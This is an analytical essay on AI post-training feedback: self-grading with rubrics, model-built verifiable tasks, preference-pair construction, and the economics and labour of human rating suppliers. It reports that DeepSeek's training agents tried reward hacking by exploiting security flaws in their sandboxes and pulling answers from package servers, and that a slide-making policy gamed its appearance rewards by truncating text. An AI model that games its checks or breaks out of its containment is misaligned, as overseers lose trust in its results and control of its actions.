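*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases to check tasks with clear answers, but no longer uses scalar reward models for other tasks. Instead, the policy itself acts as a generative reward model and judges its own attempts using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains it both to write responses and to grade them.

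DeepSeek writes that the method needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" because the model can apply its own reasoning to new tasks. It doesn't say how many annotations that is. It also calls the scoring "highly robust" and the performance superior, but gives no figures alongside those claims.

In Meta's experiments with maths graders, training a small model to judge its own answers did not help it, which is a reason for caution about self-grading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly a thousand times as many as that model, so it may judge its own work far better. But even a large policy that has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with every blood pressure tablet may give that advice and then approve it. A doctor's rubric that names the risk would catch the mistake, but one that only requires "accurate medical information" might not.

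Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used its Kimi K2 model as its own critic. Nain (2025) notes in *Kimi K2*, a summary of the model's technical report, that Moonshot combined verifiable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward". The model writes several responses to a prompt and compares them using written rubrics, and the comparisons determine this reward.

If the model writes four answers to the ibuprofen question, there are six pairs to compare. With a consistent critic, the answers would get three, two, one and zero wins, from best to worst. These counts are enough to determine which answers training should make more likely, even though nobody has defined what a perfect answer would score.

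Moonshot keeps the critic calibrated by training it on tasks with verifiable answers. Without such checks, the critic's judgments could become less accurate, especially as the policy learned to produce outputs that the critic scores highly. When the policy attempts a maths problem several times, a program can identify the correct solutions, and Moonshot trains the critic to prefer them. Because the policy keeps producing new solutions, the critic's training data includes the policy's current mistakes. This is consistent with Meta's finding that the best grader had trained on the policy's own answers.

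The method assumes that a critic which improves at maths will also improve at judging advice or prose. Some skills probably carry over, such as checking whether a conclusion follows from the steps before it, but a bias towards padding might remain. A critic could pick the correct solution in 95% of maths pairs and still choose the wordier of two condolence letters every time, and further maths problems would not reveal that bias. The language models in Skywork's tests matched more of the verified labels on objective questions than on subjective ones. Moonshot would need human judgements of ordinary writing to find out whether its critic has the same weakness.

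Moonshot continued to use generative reward models for Kimi K2.5. These models judged agents' attempts on qualities such as helpfulness and how strictly the agents followed instructions. *Kimi K3* (2026), the report on a later, larger model, describes reinforcement learning on general tasks, coding and agent tasks.

### Models that build the tests

Training with verifiable rewards requires tasks with reliable checks, and skilled people take a long time to write such tasks. DeepSeek now has models do much of this work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes each task as a combination of a problem, an environment and a system that verifies the result. The company trains a model to build these tasks and rewards it for making them difficult and free of serious flaws.

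For coding tasks, one agent decides whether a software project can run in an isolated container and whether a program could verify changes to it. The agent chooses a starting point in the project's history, designs a task and lists what the tests should check. Some tests must fail before the work is done and pass afterward. Others must pass both before and after, to catch solutions that break something else. A second agent writes the tests, sets up the environment and deletes anything that gives away the answer.

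Several other agents then attempt the task. An inspection agent reads their attempts and looks for factual errors, mismatches between the description and the tests, and loopholes. If it finds a problem, a repair agent fixes the task and the inspection starts again.

This process targets faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek also audits a task again whenever a new training run uses it, since the new attempts may reveal faults that earlier ones didn't. But an inspection agent can still miss the same faults that the agents that built the task missed.

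DeepSeek gathers raw material for training from employees and outside partners, who use its latest model in their work and can choose to send back their sessions. Employees also report failures. The company recreates the circumstances of these failures, including imitations of the software involved, and trains the model on them. A complaint that the model botched a spreadsheet is a human judgement of an output, but DeepSeek uses it to create training tasks rather than as a preference label. A verification system then scores the model's performance on those tasks.

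DeepSeek attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" in post-training to better tasks and environments rather than new algorithms. V4.1-Flash solved 74.2% of DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, compared with 54.4% for V4-Flash. Comparing the released models is not enough to confirm DeepSeek's explanation, because V4.1-Flash also had a new architecture, nearly twice as many parameters and 45 trillion tokens of pretraining instead of 32 trillion.

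DeepSeek often saw agents attempt reward hacking during training by exploiting the automated checks that scored them. Some agents used recently disclosed security flaws in the systems that contained them, and some obtained answers from servers that distribute software packages. The company tightened access to the network and the operating system, and it counts an attempt as failed if the agent crashes its environment.

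A policy can also exploit checks on appearance. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu, describes training a model to make presentation slides, with rewards at three levels. The policy learned to cut off text that was too long and to manipulate the spacing excessively. Zhipu used the same reward functions to select examples for further training, so any remaining fault in those functions could affect the model through both the rewards and the selected examples.

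People then compared slides from GLM-5 with slides from its predecessor, GLM-4.5. GLM-5 won 67.5% of the comparisons overall, 60% on content and 65% on visual appeal. Zhipu presents this as support for its reward design. The result shows that people liked the new slides better, which the rewards alone could not have established. But it can't show how much the rewards contributed, because the two models differ in many other ways.

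*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) isolates the effect of training on tasks built by experts. The researchers trained Nemotron 3.5 Super separately on each of five sets of tasks from experts at the data company Surge AI, then compared each version with the original under the same conditions. Training on the software engineering tasks raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%, which cut failures by about 40%. The experts built the tasks but didn't rate individual answers. The comparison doesn't show whether tasks built by models would have worked as well.

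### Preference pairs in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, releases its training data along with its models, so anyone can examine the labels. For Tülu 3 in 2024, Ai2 had a language model judge which responses were better, and it used a similar method for OLMo 2. Ai2 had a chance to test that method with its next model.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2 first tried to improve its preference data by having newer, stronger models write the responses, but policies trained on these pairs did no better than policies trained on the OLMo 2 data. Ai2 then focused on the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses, which it calls the delta. When a GPT model judged pairs selected to have a large gap, the resulting data clearly beat the OLMo 2 data.

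The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain this. A judge that follows it picks the better of two good responses only 55% of the time when their scores differ by 0.2, but 95% of the time when they differ by 3. Replacing weak writers with strong ones can shrink the gap, because even the rejected response is now good. When that happens, the labels become noisier, and training pushes the policy away from text that has little wrong with it.

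Ai2 also made pairs with a method called delta learning, in which the chosen response always comes from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. No person or model compares the two responses, so this is not quite AI feedback in the usual sense. The label depends on a general belief about which model is better, so it is wrong whenever the weaker model gives the better response. If that happens in 5% of pairs, the labels are about as accurate as the judge's in the example with a large gap.

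The two kinds of pairs improved different skills, and combining them gave better overall results than using either alone. This suggests that a judge's ratings and a model's reputation each provide some information that the other doesn't. As Ai2 added pairs, performance on each kind of task rose to a peak and then fell, and the number of pairs at the peak varied by task.

Both kinds of data also favoured longer responses before Ai2 filtered them. In at least a fifth of the pairs that the GPT model judged, the two responses differed by 538 tokens or more, roughly 400 words. For delta-learning pairs, the figure was 564 tokens. The bias therefore persisted without a judge, probably because stronger models tend to write longer answers.

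These experiments compare one kind of model-made data with another, so they can't show how well human labels would have worked. They do show that changing which pairs of responses a judge compares can matter more than improving the responses. A developer who measured only how often the judge agrees with people would miss this effect.

### What changed between Llama 3 and Llama 4

Meta relied heavily on human annotators for Llama 3 in 2024, using their preferences and edits to train its reward model. For Llama 4 in 2025, Meta used Llama models as judges to find and discard easy examples in its fine-tuning data.

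Llama 3's annotators decided which answer was better, while the Llama judges were used to select examples worth training on. A developer could combine this selection with any amount of human rating, so the use of judges doesn't show that models took over the annotators' job.

Discarding easy examples makes sense because a model gains little from practising what it already does well. But some questions only look easy. A judge might class the question about ibuprofen as routine and remove an example that would have taught the model to ask about the user's tablets. NVIDIA reduced this risk for its agent tasks by measuring how difficult they were for a recent version of the model it was training, which is more direct than relying on a judge's estimate.

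### The pipelines side by side

| Model | Main source of the training signal | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules and tests, or the policy's own verdicts under rubrics | A "minimal" set of annotations |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Verification systems, many built and inspected by models | Work sessions and reports of failures |
| Kimi K2 | Programs, or the policy's comparisons of its own responses | Rubrics |
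| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Tests, a model that checks answers, and a generative reward model | Preferences that train the grader |
| *GLM-5* (slides) | Rewards at three levels | Comparisons of finished slides |
| *Olmo 3* | Pairs judged by a GPT model or built from a stronger and a weaker model | The choice of models and filters |
| Llama 3 | A reward model | Preference labels and edited responses |

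### What this suggests about closed developers

The reports are good evidence that these methods can produce strong models. V4.1-Flash scored 74.2% on DeepSWE, almost the same as the 74.0% that DeepSeek reports for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, V4.1-Flash scored 36.8%, well below Opus 5's 56.3%. All of these tests have checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about tone, advice or long pieces of writing, where a company might benefit most from paying people to judge.

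Closed developers can also afford more human data. At Lambert's prices, a million preference labels would cost between $1 million and $10 million, which is modest for a company that trains frontier models but large for a non-profit such as Ai2. OpenAI has trained reward models on millions of human judgements, while DeepSeek describes its annotations as minimal. The difference could be due to budgets as much as to views about which kind of label works better.

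Developers can publish a model's weights and still keep commercial secrets. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue page for Kimi K2.5 lists the labelling method for the model's training data as "Undisclosed".

Much of the fine-tuning data for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super came from other companies' models. Kimi K3 wrote the maths and science solutions, GLM-5.2 wrote the competitive programming solutions, and recent Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models wrote responses for chat. For some video questions, a Kimi model wrote the answers and judged whether they matched the reference, and NVIDIA kept those for which the model's stated confidence was at least 0.90.

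The human preferences used to train those models, and the models' own biases, can pass into Nemotron without appearing in any count of NVIDIA's labels. A company with the strongest model in some area has no better model to copy, so it must get its judgements from people, programs or its own models.

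## How much unaided human rating remains

Whether AI evaluation has replaced human rating depends on the measure, and a developer can look fully automated by one measure and heavily dependent on people by another. One measure is the share of all individual judgements that people make, counting every score given during reinforcement learning. Others are the share of stored labels that come from people and the share of spending that goes to human rating. It also matters who sets the standard for a good answer and who can overrule a grader that applies it badly.

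### One training run, counted four ways

Suppose a developer trains on 50,000 prompts. The policy writes 16 responses to each, and a model grader marks every response against 10 criteria. That makes 8 million marks. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 133,000 hours, or 64 years of full-time work.

Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile of a company that hires professionals to produce training data, reports that experts earn more than $85 an hour on average. The marking would cost about $11.3 million if experts did it at $85 an hour, and roughly $1,000 if a model did it at the price per response in *Autorubric*.

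People would also be too slow. If the run has 500 updates, each one needs 16,000 marks, so even 1,000 people working at once would delay each update by 16 minutes.

Now suppose experts wrote the criteria, spending an hour on each prompt. The developer also keeps 100,000 preference labels for a reward model. Of these, 40,000 come from people at $1 each and 60,000 from a model at less than a cent each.

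| What "replacement" refers to | What the developer counts | People's share |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgements | 8 million marks and 100,000 preference labels | 0.5% |
| Stored labels | 100,000 preference labels | 40% |
| Spending on evaluation | About $4.3 million for people, under $2,000 for models | Over 99.9% |
| Setting the standard | Criteria for 50,000 prompts | All of it |

By the first measure, replacement is old news. In 2022, a reward model already scored every response during InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

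By contrast, the share of spending can overstate the human role, because people cost so much more than models. If a model wrote all the criteria for 5 cents a prompt, people would still account for about 90% of spending, even though they no longer set the standard for any prompt.

None of these measures separates unaided human rating from rating with a model's help. The table would look the same if all 40,000 human labels came from people who had first read a model's critique.

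### What the data companies earn

No developer publishes its spending on human judgement, so the best evidence comes from the companies that supply it. According to Mercor's financial documents, reported in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it ($559 million) from developers of foundation models. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

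The $614 million was 70% more than Mercor's revenue for the whole of 2025, so 2025 revenue was about $361 million. Mercor was earning at about 3.4 times its average pace in 2025. A Chinese summary, 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, describes the 70% as year-on-year growth, which makes the rise look much smaller. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October.

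Mercor pays contractors about two thirds of its gross revenue, which is the total its customers pay. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. If they earn $85 an hour on average, they work about 11 hours a week and together do the work of roughly 8,000 full-time employees.

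Those people could finish the 8 million marks in about three days, so there is enough human labour for a single training run. But spending $11 million on it would be very wasteful when a model can do the same job for $1,000.

Figures for other companies are older or less precise. 硅星人Pro cites a 2025 Forbes interview that put Surge AI's 2024 revenue at about $1.2 billion. Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 graduates, while Sacra puts Scale's contractors at about 300,000. Such totals are a poor guide to how many people are working at any one time. Mercor has more than five million experts in its network, Foody (2026) writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, but the 30,000 who work in a typical week are 0.6% of them.

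Suppliers' revenue also leaves out judgements that developers make themselves. Insiders told 硅星人Pro that nine in ten of DeepSeek's researchers work on data. Its article also describes teams at Chinese developers that label data while they wait for computing time.

Most importantly, revenue comes from much more than rating. A customer may be paying for difficult questions, reference answers, scoring criteria, speech recordings or a simulated office. 硅星人Pro reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a complete record of a work task. A developer could buy about 1,500 preference labels at $1 each for the price of one complete record. Spending on people can therefore rise while they rate fewer outputs.

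Spending on human rating can fall for reasons other than models taking over. Meta, for example, suspended its work with Mercor in 2026 because of a security breach.

### From rating chats to writing criteria

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in this supply chain for the article that 凤凰网 translated. Some write criteria, and others check those criteria or use them to judge a chatbot's responses. Some write ideal answers, or write out the reasoning behind an answer in the style of a chatbot's. Mercor also organises teams of professionals to act out the work of an imaginary company, producing a hundred or more emails, plans and forecasts. A second team uses these files to set tasks that a model fails, then writes criteria for those tasks.

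According to Dzieza, chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable, except in software, where a program could check whether code ran. Developers then began paying professionals to define good work in fields that had no such test. On this account, developers turned to criteria because ratings no longer improved the models enough, and cheap model graders made the criteria practical to apply.

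The shift from human to model rating is far from complete. One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, first wrote questions, ideal answers and criteria for Mercor. On her next project, she judged a chatbot's conversations with real users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. She then went back to writing criteria, for questions that also had to be too hard for the model, and was paid $8 an hour less than on the first project.

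*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI also still uses ordinary human rating. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, with usernames removed. For each conversation, the contractor summarises what the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of responses. One aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

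The steps Cox describes leave the judgement to the contractor, and contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs for using AI. This is the clearest recent evidence of unaided rating at a leading developer, although some contractors may still consult a chatbot in secret.

A few hundred people can produce millions of labels. If 500 contractors worked 30 hours a week and spent 10 minutes on each conversation, they would judge about 4.5 million conversations in 50 weeks. That would be enough for the "millions" of human preference judgements behind OpenAI's reward models, although neither source connects the two figures.

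Developers still want people without specialist credentials too. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer John Horgan (2026) reprints a recruiting email he received from Mercor in November 2026. It offers generalists $40 to $70 an hour to write prompts and reference answers and to grade whether a model's output is correct, follows the instruction and is complete without padding. Horgan says Handshake AI, a competitor, offered a mathematician $185 to $400 an hour.

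Other workers describe similar jobs. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer recalls following a long guide to score a chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 and writing a reason for each score. A video editor spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor, according to Futurism, which cites an interview in the Wall Street Journal. These few accounts show that such work exists, but not how common it is.

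xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the best-known case of cuts. In 2025 it laid off at least 500 of the 1,500 people on its annotation team while still recruiting specialists in fields such as medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees*, which relies on reporting by Business Insider. The cuts fell mainly on generalists. By March 2026, xAI was looking for bankers, traders and credit analysts, as described in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026).

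In June, xAI also paused hiring of experts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). Six days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the team still had hundreds of them. The company clearly no longer wanted a large generalist workforce, but these reports don't establish that models took over the work. xAI is also unusual in employing its annotators directly, while its rivals mostly use contractors from other companies.

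### The argument that human rating is obsolete

The argument that human rating is obsolete rests on three claims: model graders agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, they cost far less, and policies trained on their judgements are no worse than those trained on human ratings. On this argument, a developer that keeps paying people to rate outputs is wasting money.

The evidence for the claim about agreement varies by task. The claim looks sound for summaries. On questions with known answers, it can understate how well models do. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini was right far more often than the online workers, though those workers weren't specialists. On subjective comparisons, Skywork's language models, working alone, matched fewer of the verified labels than people did. An agreement rate also doesn't show whether errors lean in one direction, such as towards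 longer answers.

The claim about cost is the best supported, in every domain where a model can do the job. But model graders cut the cost of producing judgements much more than the cost of verifying them, because a developer who wants to know whether the marks are right still has to pay people. In the invented run, having a person recheck 1% of the 8 million marks would take about 1,300 hours and cost $113,000, more than 100 times the price of the original grading.

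On the trained policies, Lee and colleagues' trials support the claim for summaries and helpful dialogue. Meta's experiments with maths graders and Gunjal and colleagues' work on health rubrics suggest the same, though the health rubrics needed reference answers.

Some policies trained against rubrics got worse as their rubric scores rose. For law and finance, there is no good public comparison of policies trained on experts' judgements with policies trained on a model's.

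Together, the three claims make a strong case against paying people for routine comparisons of summaries, simple chat responses, and answers that a program or a capable grader can check. They support ending human rating altogether only if developers can tell, without asking people, where graders are reliable. Supporters of the argument seldom state this premise.

### People as the anchor

The case for human raters is strongest for checking model graders against human labels. Without those labels, a developer could only measure whether graders agree with each other, which would not reveal a bias they share. Developers also have to repeat the check as the policy changes.

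People also supply content that graders lack, as the gains from human rubrics in RubricBench and from human filtering at Skywork showed.

On questions of taste, people are the anchor by definition, because a model can only predict what someone would prefer.

People who think human rating is becoming obsolete have two good replies. Human raters can be poor anchors because they contradict themselves and approve convincing errors. The anchor can also be small, as when OpenAI tuned the grader for its Rule-Based Rewards on 518 hand-labelled responses. If every developer needed only a few thousand careful labels, human raters could remain indispensable even if very few of them were still employed.

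Someone who points to the 0.5% of judgements that people make in the invented run and someone who points to the experts who wrote every criterion can both be right. They disagree about how many human judgements are needed to anchor the model's, and the answer probably varies by field. Five hundred labels may be enough to check whether a refusal contains an apology, but they would hardly cover the judgement involved in restructuring a company's debt.

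People can set the standard on paper without controlling it. An expert may write 20 criteria and never see how the grader applies them, or approve a model's draft after a glance. People remain in charge only if somebody reads a sample of verdicts, can reverse the wrong ones, and has the authority to change the criteria or stop the run.

### Whether demand for human judgement is growing

A third view is that developers will want more human judgement as models improve, but of different kinds. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, writes that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. He has a financial interest in the claim, which he made while announcing a $750 million funding round.

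The way this market works gives the claim some support. Once a supplier has covered one branch of law, it can't easily sell the same customer more of it and has to move to another. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts an occupation as covered if benchmarks include at least five test prompts on one of its tasks, and finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations qualify. Mercor also told 硅星人Pro that the leading labs have only 2% to 5% of the data they need. That estimate can't be checked, and the map covers public tests, so neither shows what developers already hold in private.

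Each expert judgement also produces more marks than it used to, because a model can apply one criterion to many responses. ExpertEval, a collection from the Chinese data company UniPat, has 3,213 cases with about 22 criteria each, or about 70,000 in total. If a policy wrote 16 responses to each case, a model applying these criteria would give about 1.1 million marks. This reuse makes each hour of experts' work more valuable, which helps to explain why developers pay so much for it, but it also means that they need fewer hours of it for a given number of marks.

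Mercor's forecasts, as 茄子 reports them, are less favourable to human labour than its slogans. The company expects its gross margin to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Direct costs, mostly payments to contractors, would then fall from 67% to 44% of revenue, so if revenue tripled, those costs would only about double.

Mercor also expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Unless its total revenue grows at least 2.7-fold, that would mean developers spend less with Mercor than they do now. To prepare, Mercor is selling to banks and other businesses and buying Deeptune, which builds simulated software for agents to practise in. According to 茄子, some researchers expect such environments to replace some human feedback, while Mercor maintains that experts will stay essential in complex, high-stakes fields such as law.

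Foody adds that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. The salary figure excludes contractors, who cost far more than the staff, but the comparison still shows how much a company that sells human expertise relies on models for its own work.

Whether demand keeps growing depends on what developers are buying. If they are collecting professional knowledge, spending should peak once they have covered the valuable fields, and models may then build new tasks from what they have learned, as DeepSeek's models already do for code. If each new generation of models makes new kinds of mistakes that only experts notice, demand will continue. We can't tell which is happening from the revenue figures, because revenue would grow rapidly in 2026 either way.

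The evidence so far indicates that spending on expert work has grown and that the work has shifted towards producing criteria, tasks and environments, but not that people are judging more outputs than before. Workers' accounts also don't suggest that demand has given them much bargaining power. Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed said that projects came to require more work in less time for lower pay.

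### What would settle the shares

To show what share of judgements people still make, developers would have to publish separate counts for people, models and programs at each stage of training. For stored labels, they would also need to record what the rater could see at the time. A label marked "Human, no model output shown except the two responses" would count as unaided, provided that the developer had also tested whether raters were secretly using chatbots.

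Suppliers could answer much of the question about spending without naming a customer. Mercor already tracks its contractors' hours with monitoring software, so it could report what share of those hours went to comparing responses, writing criteria, checking other people's work and building environments. If total hours doubled while the share spent on comparisons fell from 60% to 20%, the time spent on comparisons would have fallen by a third.

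People's authority over the grading standard is harder to express as a percentage, but developers could report how many of a grader's marks were reviewed by people, how many were overturned and what the developers did in response. Suppose reviewers check a random 80,000 of the 8 million marks and overturn 4,000. That suggests about 400,000 of all the marks are wrong. If the developer changes only the 4,000, almost all of the errors stay in the reward. People remain in control of the standard if the developer uses the review to correct the criteria and then repeats the affected training.
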